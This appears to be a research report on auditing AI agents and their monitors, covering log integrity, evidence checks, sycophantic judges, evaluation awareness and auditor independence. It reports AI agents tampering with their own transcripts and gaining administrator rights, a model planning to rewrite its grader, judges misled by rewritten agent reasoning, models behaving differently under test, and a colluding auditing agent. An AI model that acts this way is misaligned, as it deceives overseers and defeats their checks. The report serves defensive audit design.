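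The transcripts in the OpenAI investigation were at level 1. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted them, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had, but nothing in the records could have proved that they were unredacted. More surprisingly, about 7% of the transcripts weren't safe from the agents they described, which casts doubt on even the basic protection that level 1 is supposed to provide.

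A signature wouldn't have fixed this, because signing a false entry only preserves it. An auditor therefore can't judge a log's protection by its type alone, and should test whether an agent can affect what the log records before relying on it. The developer also has to make these arrangements in advance, because signing a log in August can't show that nobody changed it in July.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed or deleted enough to matter, partly because the agents had little reason to, but they couldn't confirm this from the records alone.

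Another organization's records can help where the auditee's own logs are weak. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access at that time. OpenAI's agents would have had to alter logs at two companies to fake this match. An auditor of a developer's controls could ask a cloud provider or an affected customer for its logs.

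Making logs unalterable can conflict with privacy, because transcripts can contain personal data and nobody can delete a customer's details from a log that can't be changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest protecting only the key records in this way. The law doesn't yet put much pressure on developers to protect their logs. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but doesn't require that tampering be detectable.

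### Whether the cited passage exists

Auditors' own reports can also contain invented evidence. In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the accounting firm Deloitte to review the rules and software of a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, this was an "independent assurance review", and the published report found widespread problems with the system.

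After the report came out in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that it cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars (about 290,000 US dollars).

The false references could be specific. A media enquiry, included in correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, passed on an academic's concerns about the report. One of the references it listed was to pages 47–9 of a 2021 book and named the publisher. A reader who wasn't an expert in the field would have had little reason to doubt it.

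According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte disclosed in a revised version of its review that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, and maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. The conclusions may be right despite the bad sources, but readers of the original couldn't tell which statements had real support, and the review was meant to give them that assurance. Anyone who had looked up the references before publication would have found the problem.

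This check is easier in an audit of transcripts than it was for Deloitte, because all the sources are in one place. The auditor can require every finding to include the transcript's identifier, the position of the passage and its exact words. An ordinary program can then check that those words appear at that position and reject any finding where they don't. This takes seconds for thousands of findings, and the program can't report a match that isn't there.

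However, a passage may exist without supporting the claim. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI. The report was KPMG's own research, not assurance work. But the organisations it named were real, so checking only that they existed would not have caught the false claims.

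The misleading account of the malicious code change was a failure of this kind. The change and its harmless-looking description were both real, but the analysis agent misinterpreted the episode, and it took a reader who understood the context to notice. A program that matches quotations is therefore useful for quickly removing invented evidence, so that people can spend their time on the real passages.

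Findings that something did not happen are harder to check because there is no passage to cite. An early search for deception in the OpenAI transcripts missed the altered entries, which the investigators found only in later work. An auditor has to judge a finding such as "the agent found no credential theft" by how well the agent detects thefts planted in similar records.

### Whether a second pass gives the same result

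An analysis agent may give a different answer if it repeats the same work. In the test of completeness, the investigators traced three of the 15 messages about the attack to a transcript, and OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. The count could have doubled even if neither search included invented results.

Small changes in the question can affect the result as much as a new search. Using their final classifier, the investigators found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Both figures could be right under their own definitions. An auditor who reports either one should publish the exact instructions given to the auditing agent, and should settle them before seeing the results.

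Repeating everything would double the cost, but a sample is often enough. If a second pass confirms all 59 findings in a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would confirm more than 95% of the rest. The auditor should draw a separate sample from the transcripts that the agent passed as harmless, since repeating only the positive findings can't reveal anything the agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander would also have a third party reassess how well a sample of the records is protected, and use the stated population to work out again which records the auditor left out.

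The auditor should use a different model for the second pass if possible. When another analysis agent reviewed the malicious code change, it leaned further towards excusing the agent than the lenient account had. Someone who counted the two reviews as independent would have become more confident in a misleading conclusion.

When the right answers are known for some cases, checking the agent's work against them is better than repeating the work. The transcripts in the investigation had no timestamps for individual actions, so analysis agents helped write a program that estimated them from points where an agent had happened to see a clock. The investigators tested the program by hiding each known time in turn and having the program estimate it from the others.

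Across about 139,000 such tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the truth, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the known times were close together, so the tests were weaker evidence of accuracy in stretches of a transcript with few known times. OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a separate check, and the estimates were within a few minutes. The investigators could trust this part of the agents' work without reading the code line by line, and they knew where it was likely to fail.

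All of this requires the auditor to keep everything needed to repeat the work: the records, the model version, the instructions and a log of every run. The investigators were working quickly and didn't always do this. They no longer remember some of the searches from their first visit, and they didn't have time to repeat some early experiments on the full set of transcripts.

Outsiders can repeat even less of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' original reasoning text, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and had the investigators paraphrase others. The transcripts remain confidential. An audit contract could address this by giving a second auditor, whom the developer doesn't choose, access to the same records for long enough to reproduce a sample of the findings.

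## Keeping the audited system's own account from deciding the verdict

Even a complete and authentic record contains the auditee's own version of events. An agent's transcript often includes the reasons it gave for each step, and a monitor may explain why it judged a transcript harmless. A developer may also dispute an unfavorable finding. The auditing agent reads these explanations alongside the evidence and may adopt them, as METR's analysis agents sometimes did in the OpenAI investigation.

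### How an agent differs from a human auditor

Human auditors can also ask management for an explanation, but under auditing standards, the answer alone is not sufficient evidence. An auditor can give an agent the same rule, though the agent may find it harder to follow than a human would.

A language model receives its instructions and the evidence as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, but a sentence inside a transcript can still influence the model like an instruction. A human auditor who reads "this access was approved" in a client's file is unlikely to mistake it for a message from her manager.

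Agents also read far more of the auditee's account than a person would. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models answer survey questions before and after reading long political texts. Grok 4 changed its position on about 27% of the questions, and GPT-5 on about 14%. Political opinions are probably easier to shift than a judgement about whether an agent copied a password, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in an audit.

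An agent's own earlier verdicts can influence it too. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge items such as pieces of code after a series of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. These earlier verdicts shifted later ones by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model was already unsure. Temkit recommends a fresh session for each item.

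Finally, models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people like agreement. Researchers dispute this, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests, but an auditor has to deal with sycophancy whatever its cause.

### An experiment with 150 borderline cases

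Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal experiment on whether an AI system can talk an AI auditor out of a finding. The system made decisions about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures in model cards, the documents developers write to describe a model's abilities and weaknesses. In each of 150 cases, the system had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the stated policy.

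The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the audited system then replied without human guidance, and the auditor gave a final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new evidence that was acceptable under the policy.

The auditor often spotted the missing evidence at once. But when the audited system replied without adding any, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant, sometimes with caveats, in 12% of cases. It never wrongly found compliance in the 25 cases without a reply. Reminding the auditor to accept real clarifications but stick to the evidence reduced these reversals from 12% to 4% of cases. The remaining failures all concerned model cards and were most common when the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning.

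The post doesn't name the models, and the comparison group is small. Even if the auditor were also wrong 12% of the time without a reply, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no errors in 25 cases. The design also couldn't show the benefits of a reply, because every decision lacked sufficient evidence. Any change to "compliant" was therefore a mistake, and the auditor never had a wrong objection to withdraw.

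### How often judges yield to an objection

Larger studies also find that judges often change their verdicts when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a response was unsafe. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and ten-turn arguments with another model changed 62% to 91%. Where the right answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes after scripted objections were for the worse, as were 70% of those after arguments with another model.

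Repeating the question or altering it trivially changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained objections. Getting the same finding when the agent is run again therefore doesn't show that the agent would keep that finding if challenged.

The researchers chose borderline items, which inflates some of these figures. On an ordinary sample for one task, scripted objections changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the arguing model still changed about 70% of them. The study had no human judges for comparison, so it doesn't show that people would be harder to sway.

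Newer models acting as auditors were better at resisting pressure from a client. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had 12 model configurations estimate figures in a fictional manufacturer's accounts, such as the allowance for unpaid debts. The client's finance chief then disagreed without offering an argument or evidence. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved their estimates towards the client's figure, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did in about a third of trials.

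Equally unsupported objections from a colleague or an outside reviewer changed more estimates than the auditee's did, so the models seem to discount people who have a stake in the result. That protection could fail if the auditee's view reached the agent through a colleague's summary. Every statement in the agent's material should therefore be labeled with its original source. Wang tested only a single objection with no supporting argument, while a developer would probably send a detailed reply and might send several.

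### Stated reasons and observed actions

An audited agent can influence the verdict without replying to the auditor, because its transcript already contains its reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much this matters using 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' stated reasoning but left their actions and the screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged whether each agent had completed its task.

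One kind of rewriting raised the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o passed by about 27 percentage points, to nearly double its original level. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the increase was only about 7.5 points. Judges that were similarly accurate on the original records differed in how easily the rewritten reasoning misled them, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the weakness. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

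When a program can check the outcome, the auditor doesn't need to rely on the agent's description. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares an agent's claim to have finished a task with a separately verified result. For example, if an agent says it deleted a file containing a copied password, the auditor can check whether the file still exists.

### Rules for handling the auditee's account

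The auditor can have the agent judge the actions before the agent reads anyone's interpretation of them. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested something similar in a simulated supply chain. Six agents each handled one step and filed a report, and an auditing model used the reports to work out where a fault had entered. When none of the six agents had named the right step, the auditing model found it only 4.1% of the time. Deleting only the line in each report that gave the agent's suspected origin of the fault raised this to 45.2%.

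But when one of the agents had named the right step, deleting the line reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. On these figures, withholding the agents' conclusions helps overall if they are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did 8.5 to 39 points better without wrong conclusions. In a second simulation, of software delivery, withholding correct conclusions did not clearly hurt performance.

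Removing an agent's reasoning altogether can also make verdicts less accurate. In *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini recognised about 13 percentage points fewer of the tasks that agents had really completed when it couldn't see their reasoning. Reasoning text can also reveal a violation, as when o3 described its plan to rewrite the program grading its work. Showing the auditor the reasoning after its first verdict therefore seems better than deleting it, although neither study tested that order. An admission in the reasoning is worth investigating, but the auditor should accept an excuse only if other parts of the record support it.

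The auditor should also fix the criteria before the auditing agent reads the evidence. "The agent used a credential without recorded permission" leaves less room for argument than "the agent used a credential inappropriately". But fixed criteria are only a partial remedy. In *Gaming the Judge*, having judges list a task's requirements first helped some models, but not consistently. Warning judges not to trust the audited agent's reasoning reduced the rise in false passes from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

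An auditor should change its verdict only if the audited system's reply supplies new evidence. Strange Loop Canon suggests a practical version of this rule. If the auditor objected that a requirement lacked support, it must either receive evidence that meets the requirement or explicitly drop the requirement and explain why. The post concedes that this may be too strict, because a reply can contain a sound new analysis of old facts. The auditor could also accept a reply that points to a specific passage it overlooked or misread, provided that someone checks the passage.

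Agents seem able to respond to evidence. In Wang's experiment, 11 of the 12 configurations gave significantly more weight to the client's explanation when supporting documents came with it. Wang proposes telling agents to treat an unsupported objection as a request for more evidence, but hasn't tested this.

The last safeguard is a second reader who gets the transcript, the criteria and any new records, but none of the arguments in the auditee's reply. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how eight models responded to arguments against their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Seven accepted an argument more often when it came as a reply in the same conversation than when a new conversation presented it side by side with their original answer. A reader who never sees the argument should be even harder to sway, but could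 repeat the first agent's mistake. Using a different model family makes that somewhat less likely and reduces self-preference.

### A before-and-after log

The auditor should save the agent's verdict and reasons before the auditee replies, because the final explanation may not show what changed the agent's mind. When models in Wang's experiment revised an estimate, they usually worked it out again from the case material and didn't mention the person who had objected, so the final version on its own looked like independent reasoning.

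Academic peer review has a similar problem. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that the overall score changed in 29.7% of reviews after the authors replied, and that some datasets keep only the final score. Pairing that final score with the original review changed which AI model appeared best at predicting scores.

Suppose an auditing agent finds four transcripts in which the monitor in the running example seems to have missed a credential theft, and the developer disputes three of the findings. The log might look like this:

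| Transcript | Verdict before reply | Content of the reply | Agent's verdict after reply | Second reader's verdict | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violation | A permission record from before the action, which the auditor confirms in the access system | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| B | Violation | An argument that the access was reasonable, with no new record | Harmless | Violation | Violation |
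| C | Violation | The location of a passage, which the agent had overlooked, where the user grants access | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| D | Violation | None | Violation | Violation | Violation |

For transcript C, the second reader is told where the passage is but doesn't see the developer's explanation of it. The log exists to catch cases like transcript B, where the agent changed its mind without new evidence.

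Small differences in these rules can change the audit's verdict. Suppose there are ten cases of each of the four kinds, and the monitor caught 170 other violations. Before the replies, its detection rate is 170 out of 210, or 81%. If the auditor accepts all of the agent's changes, only the ten cases like D remain as misses, and the rate rises to 170 out of 180, or 94%. Under the evidence rule, the ten cases like B also remain, and the rate is 170 out of 190, or 89%. The monitor reaches the 90% the developer claimed only if the auditor counts arguments as evidence.

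An accreditor could use the same log to test an agent in advance, by letting a mock auditee reply to the agent's findings about planted flaws and harmless cases. The accreditor could then measure how easily the agent yields by the share of correct findings it abandons, and whether it can still accept a correction by the share of wrong findings it withdraws. Wang recommends repeating such tests after every model update.

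### What a right of reply corrects

Auditors make mistakes, and the auditee is often the first to notice them. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) estimates that about 20% of the papers accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, benefited from higher scores after the authors replied. Precise answers backed by evidence were the most likely to accompany a higher score, while vague ones had little effect. Some of the increases may have been undeserved, since reviewers also tended to move towards one another's scores.

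Whether replies from the audited system make an AI judge more accurate depends on how often the judge was initially wrong. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, a full counterargument led models to correct 66% of their wrong answers but abandon 45% of their right ones. If these rates applied to 100 audit findings of which 10 were wrong, replies would lead the judge to correct about 7 findings and abandon about 41 right ones. If 60 were wrong, it would correct about 40 and abandon about 18. At these rates, replies would improve accuracy only if more than about 40% of the findings were wrong.

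This suggests different rules for different stages of an audit. When violations are rare, almost all of an agent's first flags can be false alarms, so the developer's explanations could remove many errors at that stage. Once a person has confirmed the findings, most should be right, and an agent that reconsiders them is more likely to do harm. The developer should still be able to reply, but a person should decide whether the reply justifies a change.

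### Systems that recognise a test

If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its behaviour can mislead an auditor as much as its explanations can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether 746 transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model in each closed family did best, so current models may well score higher. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from real ones.

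A model that recognises a test when asked won't necessarily act differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In some, altering a model's awareness of the test changed how safely it behaved, but in others, adding or removing reasoning about being tested had little effect on open-weight models' answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

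In the running example, a monitor that recognised planted violations might examine them more carefully than ordinary transcripts. It could then catch all 29 in the test and far fewer in use. To reduce this risk, the auditor should put the planted transcripts into the monitor's normal workload in the usual format. A separate model can then try to pick them out. If it succeeds, the monitor might recognise them too, and the auditor should limit the conclusion to performance under test conditions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes restricting audit claims in this way whenever behaviour may differ between testing and use.

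The auditor can also compare the monitor's results on planted violations with its results on real ones from past logs. Neither the monitor nor the agents it watched had much reason to suspect an audit when those logs were recorded. Real violations are rare, so this comparison may detect only a large difference.

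## Dividing the audit between agents, fixed checks and people

Agents can read far more than people can, but they miss violations and can be swayed by arguments. A fixed program, which is ordinary software with rules written in advance, gives the same answer every time but detects only what its author anticipated. People can notice questions that nobody thought to ask and can be held accountable for the result, but they work slowly and lose concentration.

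A sensible division is to use fixed programs for questions the auditor can state exactly, agents for searches that are too large for people, and people for tasks that depend on judgement or carry responsibility. Agents should only do searches whose results a program or a person can check.

| Task | Who or what does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claims and kinds of violation to examine | Person, with suggestions from agents | There is no answer key, and an omission here affects everything later |
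| Checking that records are complete and unaltered | Fixed program | Identifiers and hashes either match or don't |
| Testing a permission limit | Fixed program and agent | The forbidden action succeeds or fails, and an agent may find routes the programmer missed |
| Staging violations | Agent | Producing hundreds of realistic cases would take people too long |
| Scoring the monitor on staged violations | Fixed program | The answers are known, so scoring is only counting |
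| Searching real transcripts | Agents from different model families | There are too many for people |
| Deciding what a quoted passage means | Person, where the verdict depends on it | Agents can misread the context |
| Interviewing staff | Person | Engineers may say more to a colleague |
| Weighing the developer's reply | Person | Agents abandon correct findings under pressure |
| Judging adequacy and signing | Person | Accreditation rules require it, and someone must answer for the certificate |
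| Retesting after a change | Fixed program and agent | Changes can come within days |

Scoring the monitor with a fixed program avoids several problems with LLM judges. If the auditor already knows which transcripts contain violations, the program only has to compare that list with the list of transcripts the monitor flagged, so self-preference and shared errors can't distort the count. They could still distort the test set, because an agent from the monitor's model family might stage mostly violations that are easy for the monitor to catch. People should therefore choose the kinds of violation, and agents from several model families should stage them.

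### Findings that a program can check

An auditor needs to trust an agent less when the agent's finding is much easier to check than to produce. For example, an agent may have to search 100,000 transcripts to find one in which another agent sent a known password out of the company. Once it reports the position of the message, a program can confirm in a fraction of a second that the password is there. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the agent was biased or careless, because a false report would fail the check. The auditor does have to trust the checking program, but that program can be short enough for a person to read.

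Mathematicians have used this approach on a far larger scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core program has checked every step, so nobody has to read the lines to know that the steps are valid.

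The work also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the theorem and prove it a different way.

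A proof checker such as Lean confirms only the statement it receives, so a person still has to check that it is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake, but a mistake that made a statement easier to prove could go unnoticed.

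This leaves people with much less to read. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's theorem means, while the proof is 43.1 million lines long. In an audit, people would likewise read the definition of a violation and the checking program instead of every transcript.

The person also needs a way to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Borrowing the machine is harmless in mathematics because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But an auditor who borrowed the auditee's machine would depend on the auditee again.

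Audit claims differ in how far a program can check them:

| Claim | What a program can check | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor read every transcript | Both sets of identifiers match | Whether the list of transcripts is complete |
| A person reviewed every flagged transcript within a day | Access records and times | Whether the reviewer paid attention |
| The test environment has no internet access | Attempts to connect fail | Whether the attempts covered every route |
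| An agent used a password without permission | The password's use, and the lack of a permission record | Whether someone gave permission informally |
| The monitor's detection rate is adequate | The arithmetic | How much harm the missed violations could do |

Developers could run their systems in ways that make more claims checkable. For example, if every permission had to go through a system that issued a numbered record, informal permission would no longer count, and a program could settle most disputes about passwords.

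### Grading the independence of the arrangement

Even a sensible division of tasks can fail if the auditee controls the auditor, both use the same model, or someone can rewrite the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each of these weaknesses separately, from 0 to 3, instead of calling an audit independent or not.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the auditee | Protection of the evidence |
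|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system's own report |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider can rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
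| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and fixed checks that run without the auditee | Records from attested hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved certificate needs to exploit only one weakness. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get a 0 overall if it ran the auditee's model on the auditee's own reports.

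METR and Redwood's investigation of the OpenAI incident would score about 2 for control, at most 1 for technology, because OpenAI supplied and hosted the analysis model, and 1 for evidence. Its overall grade would be 1 at best, even though the investigators belonged to separate organisations and took no fee. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that existing rules mostly cover control. ISO/IEC 42006 regulates the certifier's impartiality but not shared models or the protection of logs, and the same is true of New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software.

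Their protocol has seven steps:

1. The auditor lists the agents under audit, their tools, their access rights and the systems they act on, and makes the same list for its own agents.
2. It maps who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, which gives the grade for control.
3. It compares the models, tools and safeguards that both sides are actually running. If either side withholds this information, the technology grade can't exceed 1.
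4. It grades the protection of each key record and notes the record's declared scope.
5. It probes the system with staged attacks and other tests, based on a stated list of threats. The tests must run on technology at least one grade away from the auditee's.
6. A named person weighs the evidence and issues or withholds the opinion.
7. The report gives the opinion, the three grades and the share of key records with a declared scope. If anyone has measured the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates, it gives both.

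Each step produces something an outsider can check. For example, an outsider can compare the map of who controls whom against contracts and payment records, and can repeat a sample of the tests.

To compare different arrangements, Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled the audit of an agent that checks a company's invoices. They considered four faults:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning
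- a duplicate invoice with altered payment details
- an operator who rewrites the log
- an auditing agent that secretly cooperates with the agent it audits

If the records contain enough evidence of the fault, the calculation is:

**Chance that the audit reports a fault = chance of catching it × chance of reporting it once caught**

An auditor has no chance of catching a fault if the records don't contain enough evidence. Its chance of catching a fault that the auditee missed depends on how much technology the auditor and auditee share. In the model, this chance rises from 9.9% at grade 0 to 85.9% at grade 3, except for faults that a fixed check settles. The chance of reporting a fault depends on who controls the auditor. It is 60% for an internal team, 90% for an external firm and 100% for an auditor whom a third party appoints.

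The last column below gives the chance for whichever of the four faults the arrangement is worst at reporting.

| Arrangement | Control, technology, evidence | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, auditee's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
| External firm, auditee's model family, protected records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
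| External firm, different models, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 0% |

In this model, an internal team with protected records and AI models that differ from the auditee's does almost six times as well as an external firm that uses the auditee's model family. The external firm catches only 9.9% of problems, though it reports 90% of those it catches.

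These percentages come from assumptions, not measurements of real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander took one input from Kohli's panel of judges and another from an engineering standard, and chose the rest. They warn against quoting the results as expected detection rates. For example, if the fixed program helped only with the faults it was written to catch, the internal team's 51.6% would fall to 30.6%. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors find for themselves.

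The advantage of different models doesn't depend much on the internal team's honesty. With the other inputs unchanged, the team would do better than the external firm as long as it reported more than about a tenth of what it caught.

But the assumption that an external firm reports 90% of the faults it catches looks much too generous. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported at most about one violation in eight. At that rate, even an external firm with different models and protected records would report only about 10% of faults instead of 77.3%. The model may therefore greatly understate how much it matters who pays the auditor.

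Ghanem and Al-Bander also doubt their own minimum grades. For high-risk systems, they suggest a minimum of 2 on all three scales, which gives a worst-case detection rate of 45.8% in the model. The internal team with different models detects more but fails because it scores 1 for control. With fixed minimums, a strength on one scale can't make up for a weakness on another, so they treat the minimums as placeholders until someone measures how well real arrangements detect planted faults. Until then, the three separate grades are more informative than the lowest one alone.

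### Signing for work that nobody can read in full

A high grade doesn't show whether the agents' findings are correct, and the signatory remains responsible for them. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), from the UK regulator, the FRC, states that AI tools don't change accountability for audit quality. The guidance describes people setting an agent's initial goal and reviewing its work at chosen control points.

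The signatory can review the agents' file on the monitor by rechecking a random sample of its findings. Suppose the file contains 1,200 findings. If she rechecks 59 and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the findings are wrong, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At five minutes per finding, this takes about five hours.

A larger sample supports a stronger conclusion. Accountants use tables of such limits. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces the following limits, which assume a large number of findings.

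| Findings rechecked | Highest likely error rate, no errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

She should recheck more findings when the result is close. An error rate of 5% across 1,200 findings would mean 60 mistakes. That wouldn't matter if the monitor had failed by a wide margin, but a few wrong findings could reverse a narrow pass. She should recheck every finding that could change the verdict and sample the rest.

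The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists omissions as one way a language model's output can be deficient. Rechecking the agents' findings can't reveal what they missed, and sampling the transcripts they cleared does little better. If they cleared 29,000 transcripts, a sample showing an error rate below 5% could still mean more than 1,400 missed violations, when such a batch would normally contain 29. Planting flaws and checking whether the agents report them is a better test for omissions.

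The calculation assumes that the signatory notices every error in her sample. If she notices only half of them, finding none in a sample of 59 supports an error rate below about 10%, not 5%. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, similarly explains that the statistics cover whether the sample contains its fair share of errors, not how well the auditor examined each item.

She will probably miss some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels that they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A signatory with a deadline and a well-written report to review faces a similar temptation to accept what it says.

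An explanation from the agent may make this worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software vulnerabilities, reports from earlier research on people that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The agent should therefore give the signatory the exact passage and the rule it breaks before any long account of its reasoning.

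People also rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The signatory could read each sampled transcript and record her own verdict before the software reveals the agent's. This adds little time, because she has to read the transcript anyway. Planting errors in the sample would show how many she catches.

Professional guidance so far gives little help with this. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) summarises the FRC's advice as requiring reviewers to be competent, sceptical and alert to automation bias. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, one commentator was disappointed that the guidance covers automation bias in a single paragraph on page 35.

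### What agents can do that human auditors can't

Agents can keep checking controls between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose combining automated monitoring with periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. If a monitor's model changes several times a year, an annual audit would miss some versions, but agents could test each one within days by staging new violations.

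Frequent testing gives an inadequate monitor more chances to pass by luck. If such a monitor has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the auditor runs an independent test every week, it has a 93% chance of passing at least once in a year. A developer that could choose which result to publish would nearly always have a pass to show, so the auditor must publish every result.

Agents also make audits easier to repeat. If the developer disputes a finding, a second auditor can run the same version of the agent on the same records, then change one instruction and see whether the result changes. This helps show what caused the disagreement, although a repeated result can still be wrong.

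An agent's most distinctive advantage over a human inspector is that an auditor can erase its memory. Developers often withhold records because a human inspector might remember trade secrets and later work for a competitor. An agent could read the records, report a limited answer and then have its memory of them erased.

An early version of this idea concerned markets for information. Buyers need to see information to know what it is worth, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), AI agents inspected information for buyers in a simulated market and forgot whatever they didn't buy.

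The proposal to use erasable agents as auditors of AI appears to come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), in which Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered how rival states could check each other's AI development without stealing secrets. Fixed tests would require inspectors to anticipate everything. Human inspectors could adapt their tests along the way but might carry secrets out, so the states might have to physically isolate volunteers. AI auditors could also adapt, and inspectors could wipe the agents' memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues mentioned this idea only briefly and considered it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough.

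Researchers have also built parts of such a system. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs fixed tests inside protected hardware, so the developer and the auditor don't have to show each other the model or the test questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts an AI agent in the auditor's place. The agent runs in protected hardware, reads the owner's private files and keeps no memory between sessions. The outside party sends it questions, and a filter limits its answers to true, false, unsure or error. Both sides sign a chain of hashes that records which files the agent read.

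Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code implemented what the paper described. The system also correctly rejected code that didn't match the paper.

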